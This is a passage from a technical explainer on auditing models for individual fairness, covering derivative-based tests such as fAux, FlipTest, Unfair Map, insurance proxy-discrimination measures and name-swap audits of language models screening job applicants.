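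| Difference between man and woman with the same U | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With δ = 0.15, the second rule violates the LIC for men, but the first does not. Only the last row describes something that could happen to an applicant, and it is the same under both rules.

Castiglione and colleagues state in a footnote that c need not be continuous, because they will use the auxiliary model to relate it to the inputs. That model estimates the probability that someone belongs to a group, and a probability can change in small steps. RBC Borealis describes it as a "surrogate for protected group membership". This makes the derivative computable, but it doesn't fix the problem with the theorem. A slightly higher probability of being a man means that a record looks slightly more typical of men, whereas the definition compares people of different sexes.

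*Tuning Derivatives* recommends comparing outputs directly when an attribute is discrete. It uses derivatives for continuous attributes such as age, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of values. Fifty ages, for example, make 1,225 pairs. But an auditor who only wants the largest difference for one person needs just fifty runs of the model, one for each age, because that difference is the highest output minus the lowest.

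Direct comparison also has an advantage for continuous attributes. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) gives an example where treating the slope at a point as the effect of a one-unit increase causes an error almost as large as the true change in the prediction.

### Passing the test at every observed point

If c is continuous, a fair model has a slope of zero everywhere, so it meets the LIC for any δ. Meeting the LIC is therefore necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

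The model in the previous section that scored women 0.007 and men 0.993 had a derivative of 0.07 at both ends, so a threshold of 0.05 would have caught it. A steeper curve escapes any realistic threshold:

f(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(c − 0.5)))

This gives women a score of about 0.000000002 and men a score equally close to 1. The slope reaches 10 halfway between them, but it is only 0.00000008 at c = 0 and c = 1, so an auditor who tests every man and woman in the dataset would find nothing wrong.

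Even with a tolerance of zero, the criterion can miss a model's dependence on a protected attribute. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a tiny network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero. Testing at x = 0 would still reveal the dependence, but a second ReLU can make the derivative zero there too. If c is 0 for women and 1 for men, the function ReLU(2c − 0.5) − ReLU(2c − 1.5) is flat at both values, yet it outputs 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

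Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three ways in which an input can be irrelevant to a model:

- Globally: the output never depends on the input.
- Locally: the output does not depend on it anywhere near one person's record.
- Pointwise: the derivative is zero at that record.

For smooth models, each property implies the next, but not the reverse. A nonzero slope rules out all three, which is the sound part of Castiglione and colleagues' theorem. Raskutti and colleagues classify individual fairness as a local property and counterfactual fairness as a global one. Castiglione and colleagues call their definition individual fairness, but it compares any value of c with any other, so it is a global requirement, which the LIC checks one point at a time.

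Flat spots are common where a model is most confident. Raskutti and colleagues computed the derivatives of a digit-recognition network for ten images of a handwritten 0. For the images the network classified most confidently, the derivatives were close to zero for all pixels, although the network obviously uses the pixels. Castiglione and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only a small neighbourhood and may miss discrimination far from the decision boundary. They suggest that future work could take a series of small steps away from the original record.

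### Meeting the criterion along the whole path

A low slope at every value between c and c′ does give a guarantee. The change in output is the sum of all the small changes along the way, which calculus writes as

f(c′) − f(c) = ∫ f′(t) dt, from t = c to t = c′

If a model meets the LIC everywhere with tolerance δ, its slope is never larger than δ in size, so changing the attribute from c to c′ changes the output by at most δ|c′ − c|, which gives the output tolerance ε. For sex coded as 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 limits the effect of a swap to 0.05. For age, a limit of 0.002 per year still allows a difference of 0.08 between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. With δ = 0, changing the attribute can't change the output. *Tuning Derivatives* proves a matching result for causal diagrams. If the derivative is zero along every directed path from the attribute to the prediction, for all values, then the attribute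 has no direct or indirect effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the same fact in their method, integrated gradients, which adds up a network's derivatives along a straight line between two inputs. They show that the contributions of all the inputs add up to the total change in the prediction, even for networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks. They estimate that computing the contributions takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. If only the sex field changes, an auditor can get the same number with two calls, by running the model on each version of the record and subtracting one prediction from the other.

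Adding up slopes can also hide an output's dependence on a continuous attribute. Suppose c is age on a scale from 0 to 1 and the output is 0.5 + 0.4c(1 − c). The output rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1, so the sum from one end to the other is zero, even though people in the middle score up to 0.1 higher than the youngest and the oldest. Raskutti and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation in integrated gradients. The limit of δ|c′ − c| avoids this because it uses the size of the slope at every point.

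An auditor can check only finitely many points, though, and a sudden step could lie between two of them. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast the slope can change, so suppose the second derivative never exceeds M in size. If the auditor checks points a distance h apart, every value of c is within h/2 of one of them, so the slope can't exceed δ + Mh/2 anywhere. For the steep curve above, M is about 154, and keeping Mh/2 below 0.1 would take around 770 points.

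### A guaranteed change from a single steep point

A limit on curvature also strengthens the theorem. The original proof shows only that some difference exists, however small. If the slope at c exceeds δ and the second derivative is at most M in size, the output must change by at least

δ² / (2M)

for some change in c, provided a step of δ/M stays within the attribute's range. To see why, suppose the slope is positive (the negative case is a mirror image):

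1. The slope starts above δ and can fall by at most M per unit of c. After a distance t, it is therefore still above δ − Mt.
2. Adding up the slope over a step of length s gives a change in output of at least δs − Ms²/2.
3. This is largest at s = δ/M, where it equals δ²/M − δ²/(2M) = δ²/(2M).

The step can go up or down, so there needs to be room on only one side. With δ = 0.2 and M = 0.8, a step of 0.25 changes the output by at least 0.025. The curve 0.5 + 0.4c(1 − c) has a slope of 0.4 at c = 0 and a second derivative of −0.8 everywhere, so this bound applies to it, and the table above shows an actual change of 0.075 for that step. Using the actual slope in place of δ gives a bound of 0.10 at a step of 0.5. The curve rises by exactly that much, so no better guarantee is possible from the slope and M alone.

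An auditor can choose δ by solving the formula for it. If differences up to ε are acceptable, a slope above √(2Mε) proves that some difference is at least ε, as long as the step fits. For ε = 0.05 and M = 0.8, that slope is about 0.28. For the rapidly wiggling sine curve, M is 1,000, so a slope just above 0.2 would guarantee a change of only 0.00002.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how a programmer codes the attribute. Changing the codes from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, for example, doubles the scale, which halves the slope and divides M by four, so the ratio stays the same. This holds only if the auditor puts the measured slope into the formula rather than a fixed threshold.

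For a two-valued attribute, s has to be 1, so step 2 guarantees a difference of at least δ − M/2. This bound is above zero only if M is less than 2δ, so the curve has to be fairly straight. The small loan network in the previous section meets this condition easily. If sex has no effect on income, the LIC uses the network's derivative for the man on $70,000, which is 0.057. Between c = 0 and c = 1, M is about 0.007, so a swap must change his score by at least 0.053. The actual change is 0.06.

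These guarantees are hard to use on a large network. M has to account for every step from the attribute to the output, including how the attribute affects income and other inputs, which the auditor may not know. A cautious estimate of M will often be so large that the guaranteed change is negligible. In a ReLU network, the slope can jump at a kink, and then no finite M applies. For example, a sharp peak made of two straight lines can have a slope of 0.4 but rise by only 0.0004.

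Smoother components avoid the jumps. *Tuning Derivatives* recommends one called ELU, because training a model to have small derivatives requires differentiating twice. In its usual form, ELU has a second derivative that also jumps at zero, but it stays between 0 and 1, and the curvature argument only requires it to be bounded.

### When a violation does prove unfairness

To conclude from a violation that a model wronged someone, one must also accept the theorem's definition of fairness. Castiglione and colleagues point out that women in the Adult census data work fewer hours a week on average, and they consider it fair to use hours to predict income. If a model uses hours, its output depends on sex and it can violate the LIC. They therefore want a person to review which inputs caused the violation.

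They also warn against using the test when the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. If managers have underrated women's work, a developer might correct for this by adding points to women's predicted ratings. The corrected model may predict women's actual performance more accurately, but the LIC could flag it because its output depends on sex.

A derivative above δ proves that a model fails individual fairness when all of these conditions hold:

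- Individual fairness means identical outputs for people who share z⊥, so every difference that the attribute causes counts as unfair, including differences through inputs such as hours worked.
- The derivative includes the attribute's true effect on the other inputs, or the auditor's estimate of it is off by less than δ.
- The output has a well-defined slope at the record under test.
- The attribute can take values arbitrarily close to the person's own. If it has only two values, coded 0 and 1, the second derivative between them must instead stay below 2δ in size.
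- If fairness allows differences up to ε, the guaranteed change must also exceed ε. For a continuous attribute, this means that δ²/(2M) is above ε and a step of δ/M stays in range. For a two-valued one, δ − M/2 must be above ε.

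## Testing a model that never sees the protected attribute: the fAux experiments

A model without a sex field has no derivative with respect to sex. The local independence criterion gets around this by following the protected attribute c through the inputs x that it influences:

∂f/∂c = ∇f_tar · ∂x/∂c

Here f_tar is the target, the model under test. Its gradient, ∇f_tar, lists how fast the output changes with each input, and software can compute it. ∂x/∂c lists how fast each input changes with the attribute. Nobody can observe this, because no applicant appears in the data both as a man and as a woman. Castiglione and colleagues estimate it with an auxiliary model, so their test is called fAux.

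### Running the auxiliary model backwards

The obvious approach would be to train a model that predicts x from c. Castiglione and colleagues expect this to work poorly, because there are usually far fewer protected attributes than inputs. They predict c from x instead, and then invert the result near one person's record:

1. Train the auxiliary model f_aux, a small neural network, on records that include the protected attribute.
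2. Compute its gradient ∇f_aux at the person's record, and treat f_aux as a straight-line function nearby. A small step Δx then changes the predicted attribute by ∇f_aux · Δx.
3. Find a step that changes the prediction by one unit. With two or more inputs there are infinitely many, because moving at right angles to ∇f_aux leaves the prediction unchanged.
4. Choose the shortest. A standard formula, the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, gives it as ∇f_aux / |∇f_aux|².
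5. Multiply this step by the target's gradient.

For a single protected attribute, the score is therefore

|∇f_tar · ∇f_aux| / |∇f_aux|²

Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, income and years in the current job. For one applicant, the auxiliary gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the lender's gradient is (0.05, 0.10). Dividing the auxiliary gradient by its squared length, 0.25, gives (1.2, 1.6), the shortest step that raises the predicted attribute by 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1. The same step raises the lender's output by 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.22, which is the score. With a tolerance of 0.2, fAux flags this prediction. If the lender's gradient were (0.04, −0.03), the effects of the two input changes on the lender's output would cancel and the score would be zero.

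Which step is shortest depends on the units. If the lender records job tenure in decades instead of years, the second entry of each gradient becomes ten times as large. The score of 0.22 rises to 0.25, and the score of zero rises to 0.07. If the lender records tenure in tenths of a year, the scores become 0.17 and 0.13. Choosing the shortest step therefore relies on a distance between applicants, which fAux was supposed to make unnecessary.

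### Gradient length and angle

Castiglione and colleagues illustrate their idea with a diagram in which a prediction counts as fair if either gradient is small. But the basic fAux formula divides by the square of the auxiliary gradient's length, so a small auxiliary gradient raises the score. Shrinking that gradient from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.003, 0.004) raises the score from 0.22 to 22, although no probability can change by more than 1. The gradient can be this small when the auxiliary model is almost certain of someone's group, because its S-shaped output curve is nearly flat there. Basic fAux can therefore give such people far too much weight, unlike Maughan and colleagues' measure, which gives them too little.

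A variant called fAux+NG, for "normalised gradient", divides each gradient by its own length, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the lending example, the score is 0.98 for both the large and the small auxiliary gradient. But the score also does not depend on the length of the target's gradient, so it would still be 0.98 if the lender's model were a thousand times less sensitive to both inputs. A threshold on this score limits an angle rather than a change in output, so the LIC theorem does not apply to it. Normalising also does not solve the problem of units, because it divides every entry in a gradient by the same number.

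Another variant, fAux+IG, replaces both gradients with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients between a baseline record and the person's own. This smooths out flat spots and sudden jumps, but the score depends on the choice of baseline.

### Correlated inputs can reverse the verdict

All three versions assume that the auxiliary gradient points in the direction in which the attribute moves people's inputs. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose two groups are equally large, and belonging to group 1 adds 1 to the input x₁ and nothing to x₂, so the true ∂x/∂c is (1, 0). Within each group, both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

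The best linear auxiliary model, whose output is the log-odds of belonging to group 1, has a gradient equal to the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix times the shift between groups:

```
[ 1.0  0.8 ]⁻¹   [ 1 ]     [  2.78 ]
[ 0.8  1.0 ]   × [ 0 ]  =  [ -2.22 ]
```

The table compares the true effect of the attribute with the fAux scores for three target models.

| Target's output | True change in output | fAux | fAux+NG |
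|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.8x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The model that uses only x₂ treats both groups identically, and x₂ by itself contains no information about anyone's group. Yet this model scores almost as high as the model that uses only x₁. The model 0.8x₁ + x₂ gives members of group 1 an extra 0.8 and passes the test at any tolerance.

The auxiliary model uses x₂ to remove noise. A high x₁ may mean that someone belongs to group 1, or that the noise in x₁ is high. Because the noise in the two inputs is correlated, x₂ helps to distinguish these cases. The best estimate of the noise in x₁ is 0.8x₂, so the auxiliary model uses x₁ − 0.8x₂. This raises its accuracy from 69% to 80%, but it also turns its gradient 39 degrees away from the direction in which the groups differ. A less accurate auxiliary model, trained on x₁ alone, would have had a gradient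 exactly in that direction.

Castiglione and colleagues justify the shortest step by arguing that c should have much less influence perpendicular to the auxiliary gradient than along it. In this example, the true shift has a length of 0.78 along the gradient and 0.62 perpendicular to it. The model 0.8x₁ + x₂ responds only to the perpendicular part, which fAux discards.

Using integrated gradients does not help with these linear models. fAux+IG still gives the model that uses only x₂ a nonzero score for anyone whose x₂ differs from the baseline. For the model 0.8x₁ + x₂, even the sign of the score before taking its absolute value depends on which of the person's inputs is further from the baseline, although the true effect is 0.8 for everyone.

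In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of example to criticise methods that explain a model by rating how important each input is. They call an input like x₂ a suppressor, and expect suppressors to be common. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can still predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading. They conclude that a large weight on a protected attribute may mean only that the model is removing the attribute's influence from other inputs, much as Model B did with its deduction for men.

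*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from neural networks on a test that, like fAux, multiplies a model's gradient by a direction learned from a classifier. The direction lies among the network's internal values rather than its inputs, and represents a concept such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Classifier weights separated images with and without the concept better than the difference between the two sets' averages, but that difference was closer to the true direction. In a toy example with a model that ignored the concept, using the difference in averages always gave a result of zero, while using classifier weights gave a result that depended on the angle of the noise.

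The same repair works here. The difference between the groups' average inputs is (1, 0), and an auditor can calculate it without an auxiliary model. This amounts to predicting x from c, which Castiglione and colleagues rejected. An auditor who already has a linear auxiliary model can correct it by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, a formula from brain imaging that *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to classifier weights. In the example, multiplying (2.78, −2.22) by the covariance matrix of the noise also gives (1, 0).

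However, for a linear target, this repair turns the individual test into a group comparison, because multiplying the target's gradient by the difference in average inputs gives the difference between the groups' average outputs. The two agree in this example only because the attribute shifts everyone by the same amount and nothing else distinguishes the groups.

### FlipTest and Unfair Map

Other tests compare a person with a second record instead of using a single derivative. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches members of one group to counterparts in the other by optimal transport, which chooses matches that minimize the average distance between counterparts while ensuring that the counterparts as a whole resemble the other group. The people whose decision differs from their counterpart's form the "flipset". Exact matching is unstable, and slow on large datasets, so *FlipTest*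 trains a generative adversarial network to produce the counterparts.

In the example with correlated inputs, exact optimal transport would add 1 to everyone's x₁ and leave x₂ alone, so FlipTest would give the correct result for both of the misjudged models. In practice, FlipTest approximates the transport with a network, which adds errors. When Black and colleagues mapped a group of 10,000 simulated people to another drawn from the same distribution, the classification still flipped for 315 of them.

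A real effect can be much more lopsided than that. Black and colleagues took data from a Chicago list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting and built a classifier to rely on age and narcotics arrests. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only 4 had white counterparts whom it marked as high risk. They stress that being in the flipset does not prove discrimination, since a difference between groups may be justified.

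Unfair Map, the test by Maity and colleagues, starts from a real person's inputs and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the model's error, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Differences associated with race or sex incur no penalty. The test then divides the error after this search by the error before it and averages the ratio over many people. The model counts as unfair if the lower confidence limit exceeds 1.25, the reciprocal of the four-fifths rule's threshold.

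On the Adult data, with race and gender removed from the inputs, an ordinary network had a lower limit of 3.68. A method designed to equalise group statistics raised it to 5.71, so people who are similar under the distance fared worse. A network trained for individual fairness had a lower limit of 1.02 and passed the test every time, but its training used the same kind of distance as the test.

Maity and colleagues fit linear classifiers for race and gender and use their weights to learn which differences should incur no penalty. This method has the same weakness as fAux. When they simulated errors of 5 and 10 degrees in the unpenalised direction, the test began to reject some fair models. In the example above, correlated noise caused an error of 39 degrees.

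### Biased data with known answers

To know which predictions were discriminatory, Castiglione and colleagues built their own datasets:

1. Choose two real datasets with yes/no labels. One label becomes the outcome y that the target must predict, and the other becomes the "protected attribute" c.
2. Train a generator for each dataset that produces realistic inputs for a given label.
3. Draw y and c together. A bias level of 0 makes them independent, and a level of 1 makes the link as strong as the frequencies of the labels allow.
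4. Generate inputs for y and inputs for c, and combine them. One method places them side by side. The other multiplies every input in one set by every input in the other, which mixes them thoroughly.
5. Train the target on the combined inputs and y, but not c.

The generators can also produce the same case with only c changed, so the resulting change in the target's output shows which predictions are discriminatory.

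In one pairing, c is whether a telescope reading came from a gamma ray, and y comes from a dataset about back pain. The other pairing joins two credit datasets. Gamma-ray origin is not a realistic protected attribute, but the inputs keep the noise and nonlinear relationships of real data.

The table gives each test's average precision, which measures how well its scores rank discriminatory predictions above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of predictions that are discriminatory. The "distance" test uses the length of the target's gradient, which depends on the target's sensitivity to every input. Its weighted version gives more weight to inputs that help a linear model predict c. The last column uses the true ∂x/∂c from the generators.

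| Inputs, pairing and bias level | Distance | Weighted distance | Unfair Map | FlipTest | fAux | fAux+NG | fAux+IG | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, telescope, 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Side by side, telescope, 1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Side by side, credit, 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
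| Side by side, credit, 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied, telescope, 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied, telescope, 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied, credit, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Multiplied, credit, 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

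The true gradient scored between 0.965 and 1.000 everywhere. This is good evidence that the LIC ranks predictions well, even though c had only two values, the case in which the LIC's theorem can fail. It also means fAux's errors came mainly from its estimate of ∂x/∂c.

Basic fAux was nearly perfect when the inputs were placed side by side. This arrangement is easy to test because a fair target can ignore the inputs generated from c, while an unfair one uses them. When the inputs were multiplied together, basic fAux did worse than the weighted distance test on all four datasets. Normalising the gradients raised its average precision from 0.33 to 0.88 in one case and from 0.31 to 0.98 in another. Normalising doesn't change the direction of either gradient, so most of the error in those cases must have come from the gradients' lengths.

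FlipTest's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.29, while the standard deviation for the fAux variants never exceeded 0.04. Castiglione and colleagues attribute FlipTest's variation to the difficulty of training its networks.

### Where fAux stops working

All eight datasets had a bias level of 0.5 or 1. In a wider set of simulations, Castiglione and colleagues found that fAux worked best at 0.75 and above, became less reliable at 0.5 and below, and was sometimes no better than guessing at 0.25 and below.

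If both groups are equally large and half of all people get the favourable outcome, a bias level of 0.25 means that 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other get it. The ratio of these rates is 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. An auditor could see this gap by counting outcomes in the data, but fAux could not reliably show which individual predictions depended on c.

It also did worse when the target's gradient was extremely large, and better when the auxiliary model was more accurate. The result about accuracy is consistent with the example with correlated inputs. The auxiliary model needs some accuracy, because if it cannot predict c at all, its gradient means very little. But accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient points in the right direction, and an auditor with real data has no true gradient to compare it with.

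### Ranking predictions without choosing a tolerance

Castiglione and colleagues never set δ in these comparisons because they considered the choice too dependent on the application and thought some decisions might need several thresholds. Instead, they used average precision to compare the tests over all possible thresholds. This is a fair way to compare tests whose scores have different units, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

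For the same reason, a high average precision does not help a regulator choose a threshold. Suppose that 200 of a lender's 1,000 predictions are discriminatory. A strict regulator might set a low δ that flags 300 predictions, including 180 of the 200 discriminatory ones and 120 false alarms. A higher δ might flag only 100 predictions, of which 95 are discriminatory, and miss the other 105. To choose between these thresholds, the regulator has to weigh the harm to applicants whom the test misses against the cost of investigating false alarms.

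The regulator would also need to choose a version of fAux, because a score of 0.2 is a change in output in the basic version but the cosine of an angle in fAux+NG. The regulator could try out thresholds on simulated cases, but the relationship between the score and the true change in output may be different in the lender's data.

### Adult, Bank and Chicago

For three real datasets, Castiglione and colleagues compared "fair" and "unfair" models instead of individual predictions. The protected attributes were sex in the Adult income data, age (under or over 25) in the bank marketing data, and race in the Chicago data. They trained the fair models with an adversary, a second network trained to recover the protected attribute, and penalised the model when the adversary succeeded. They trained the unfair models without this penalty. fAux gave the unfair models clearly higher scores than the fair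 ones, and separated the two groups better than the other tests did.

This experiment provides weaker evidence than the simulations. Adversarial training makes a model fairer by one standard, but nobody checked whether each prediction was fair. The experiment also used adversarial training, with the same settings, for the auxiliary models, so the test may be particularly good at detecting models trained this way.

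The fAux experiments also checked whether the tests could find proxies for the protected attribute. They ranked the inputs by how much information each carries about that attribute, and scored how closely each test's own ranking matched this one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| | Adult, sex | Chicago, race | Bank, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipTest | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| fAux | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
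| fAux+NG | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| fAux+IG | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

fAux's ranking here comes from the auxiliary model alone, so a high score shows that it can find inputs that reveal sex or race, not that the target uses them. A suppressor would also confuse it. In the example with correlated inputs, x₂ carries no information about the group, but its weight in the auxiliary model is 80% as large as that of x₁.

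The main practical advantage of fAux is its speed. On the Chicago data, training the auxiliary model took about 90 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for FlipTest's networks. fAux requires the target model's gradient, but an outside auditor could estimate it from the model's scores, as Wang and colleagues do, if the model's output is smooth. The auditor also needs people's protected attributes to train the auxiliary model, and collecting them may be illegal. Castiglione and colleagues suggest a distance-based test for such cases.

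### Measuring proxy effects in insurance prices

Some later tools require the model to take the protected attribute as an input. *FairQuant* (2024), for example, certifies neural networks whose output stays the same when only that input changes. The methods most similar to fAux come from insurance pricing.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split the derivative of a price into two parts. They start from the price an insurer would charge if it predicted costs from the permitted inputs alone. The direct effect of an input is its effect on expected costs within each group, averaged over the groups. Its proxy effect is

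∂h/∂xᵢ × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

where h is the probability that the person belongs to group 1, given their inputs, and μ(x, 1) and μ(x, 0) are the expected costs for someone with those inputs in each group. The proxy effect is zero if the input reveals nothing further about the group or if the group makes no difference to costs.

The gradient of h is an auxiliary gradient, but Abootalebi and colleagues use it for its proper purpose, which is to measure how an input changes the price by changing the insurer's estimate of a person's group. fAux instead tries to measure how the person's inputs would change with their group. In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, if members of group 1 cost €100 more, the proxy effects for someone with a 50% chance of belonging to group 1 are about €69 per unit of x₁ and −€56 per unit of x₂. The negative effect is correct because a higher x₂ lowers the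 insurer's estimate of the chance that this person belongs to group 1.

They write that they know of no earlier derivative-based framework that targets proxy discrimination through both the inputs and the pricing function, although fAux comes close. In a motor insurance portfolio, the estimated probability that a driver was a woman fell with age, by about a quarter of a percentage point per year of age when the probability was near 50%. The resulting proxy effects on prices were weak but systematic.

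In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) measure discrimination without using a direction. They find the price closest to the one charged that doesn't rely on inferring a person's group, then divide the variance of the difference between the two prices by the variance of the price charged. In their example, a permitted input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and also equals the probability of belonging to group 1. Expected costs are 0.5 + X in group 0 and 1.5 + X in group 1. An insurer who sees only X charges 0.5 + 2X. Giving both groups equal weight for everyone would produce a price of 1 + X. The difference is X − 0.5, so someone with X = 0.9 pays 0.4 too much. The variance of this difference is a quarter of the variance in prices charged, so the measure is 0.25.

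Under this approach, the price 1 + X is acceptable, even though members of group 1 pay more because their X is higher on average. Under the LIC, that difference would be a violation if group membership caused it. Lindholm and colleagues' standard is closer to the legal one for insurers, who may charge for risk but not for sex. They found substantial proxy discrimination against one ethnic group in a real insurance dataset. But their method requires good estimates of expected costs for each group at every combination of inputs, including combinations that are rare in one of the groups.

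*A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) also measures the effect for each policyholder. Its "proxy vulnerability" is the difference between a premium fitted without the protected attribute and one that takes the attribute into account. This difference is an amount of money, so a regulator could set a tolerance for it more easily than for the cosine of an angle.

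## Changing the name on a job application to a language model

To test for racial discrimination, auditors submit the same job application under different names and compare the decisions. They change the name because applications rarely have a field for race, but readers can infer race from a name. Researchers developed this method to test human employers, long before anyone used language models to screen résumés.

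For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés names such as Emily Walsh and the other half names such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants, and the gap between White-sounding and Black-sounding names was 2.1 points.

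Averages like these can hide effects in opposite directions. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, about 88% of employers treated White-sounding and Black-sounding names equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones. The résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name, so the cases of unequal treatment are not true flips. With a language model, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice in separate requests, changing only the name.

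### Flips and the directional gap

Gao and colleagues changed the names on job applications to test fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

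Let b be the number of pairs in which only the applicant with the White name gets a yes, c the number in which only the applicant with the Black name does, and n the number of all pairs. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

directional gap = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. If neither group of names had an advantage, each flip would be like a coin toss, and b − c would typically differ from zero by about √(b + c). The test divides the actual difference by this typical one and squares the result. It also subtracts 1 from the difference first, a small correction for using whole numbers:

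(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The table applies this threshold to six of the fourteen models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Yes to White name only (b) | Yes to Black name only (c) | Flip rate | Directional gap, points | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | 143 |
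| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | 47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | 104 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured White names. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the fourteen tests. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model.

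GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The resemblance is partly superficial, because the model accepted 91% of applicants. The ratio of its two acceptance rates is about 0.98, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The ratio in the 2004 experiment was 0.67.

Whether GPT-oss-120b or Gemma-4-31B looks more biased depends on the measure. GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in 2,803 pairs, about one in nine, but the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B changed its decision in only 547 pairs, but 354 of those changes favoured the Black name. GPT-oss-120b is therefore about five times worse on a test that counts individuals whose result depended on their name, but a test that compares groups detects no bias in it and a highly significant bias in Gemma-4-31B.

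Flips in opposite directions also make a group test less sensitive. The typical chance difference is √2,803, or 53 pairs, for GPT-oss-120b and √547, or 23 pairs, for Gemma-4-31B. A gap must therefore reach about 0.44 points to be significant in GPT-oss-120b, but only 0.20 points in Gemma-4-31B. The test would detect a bias of 0.3 points in Gemma-4-31B, which flips less often, but miss it in GPT-oss-120b.

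Each flip is strong evidence of individual unfairness. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so the two applicants are at distance 0 and the Lipschitz condition requires the model to treat them identically. A distance of 0 is easier to defend here than in the lending examples, where people could disagree about which inputs matter. But a decision can depend on a name without depending on race. Gao and colleagues did not replace one White name with another, or submit the same name twice. If changing Emily Walsh to Allison Baker also flipped 11% of GPT-oss-120b's decisions, then its flip rate of 11.7% would be weak evidence that its decisions depend on race.

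This problem affects the directional gap less, because the effects of particular names tend to cancel out over many names. The results are therefore better evidence that Gemma-4-31B favours Black names than that GPT-oss-120b's flips are related to race. Another reason to doubt GPT-oss-120b's figures is that it accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in a similar gender test, although Gao and colleagues used the same prompt. The change in names can hardly explain such a large difference.

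### Proving that an effect is small

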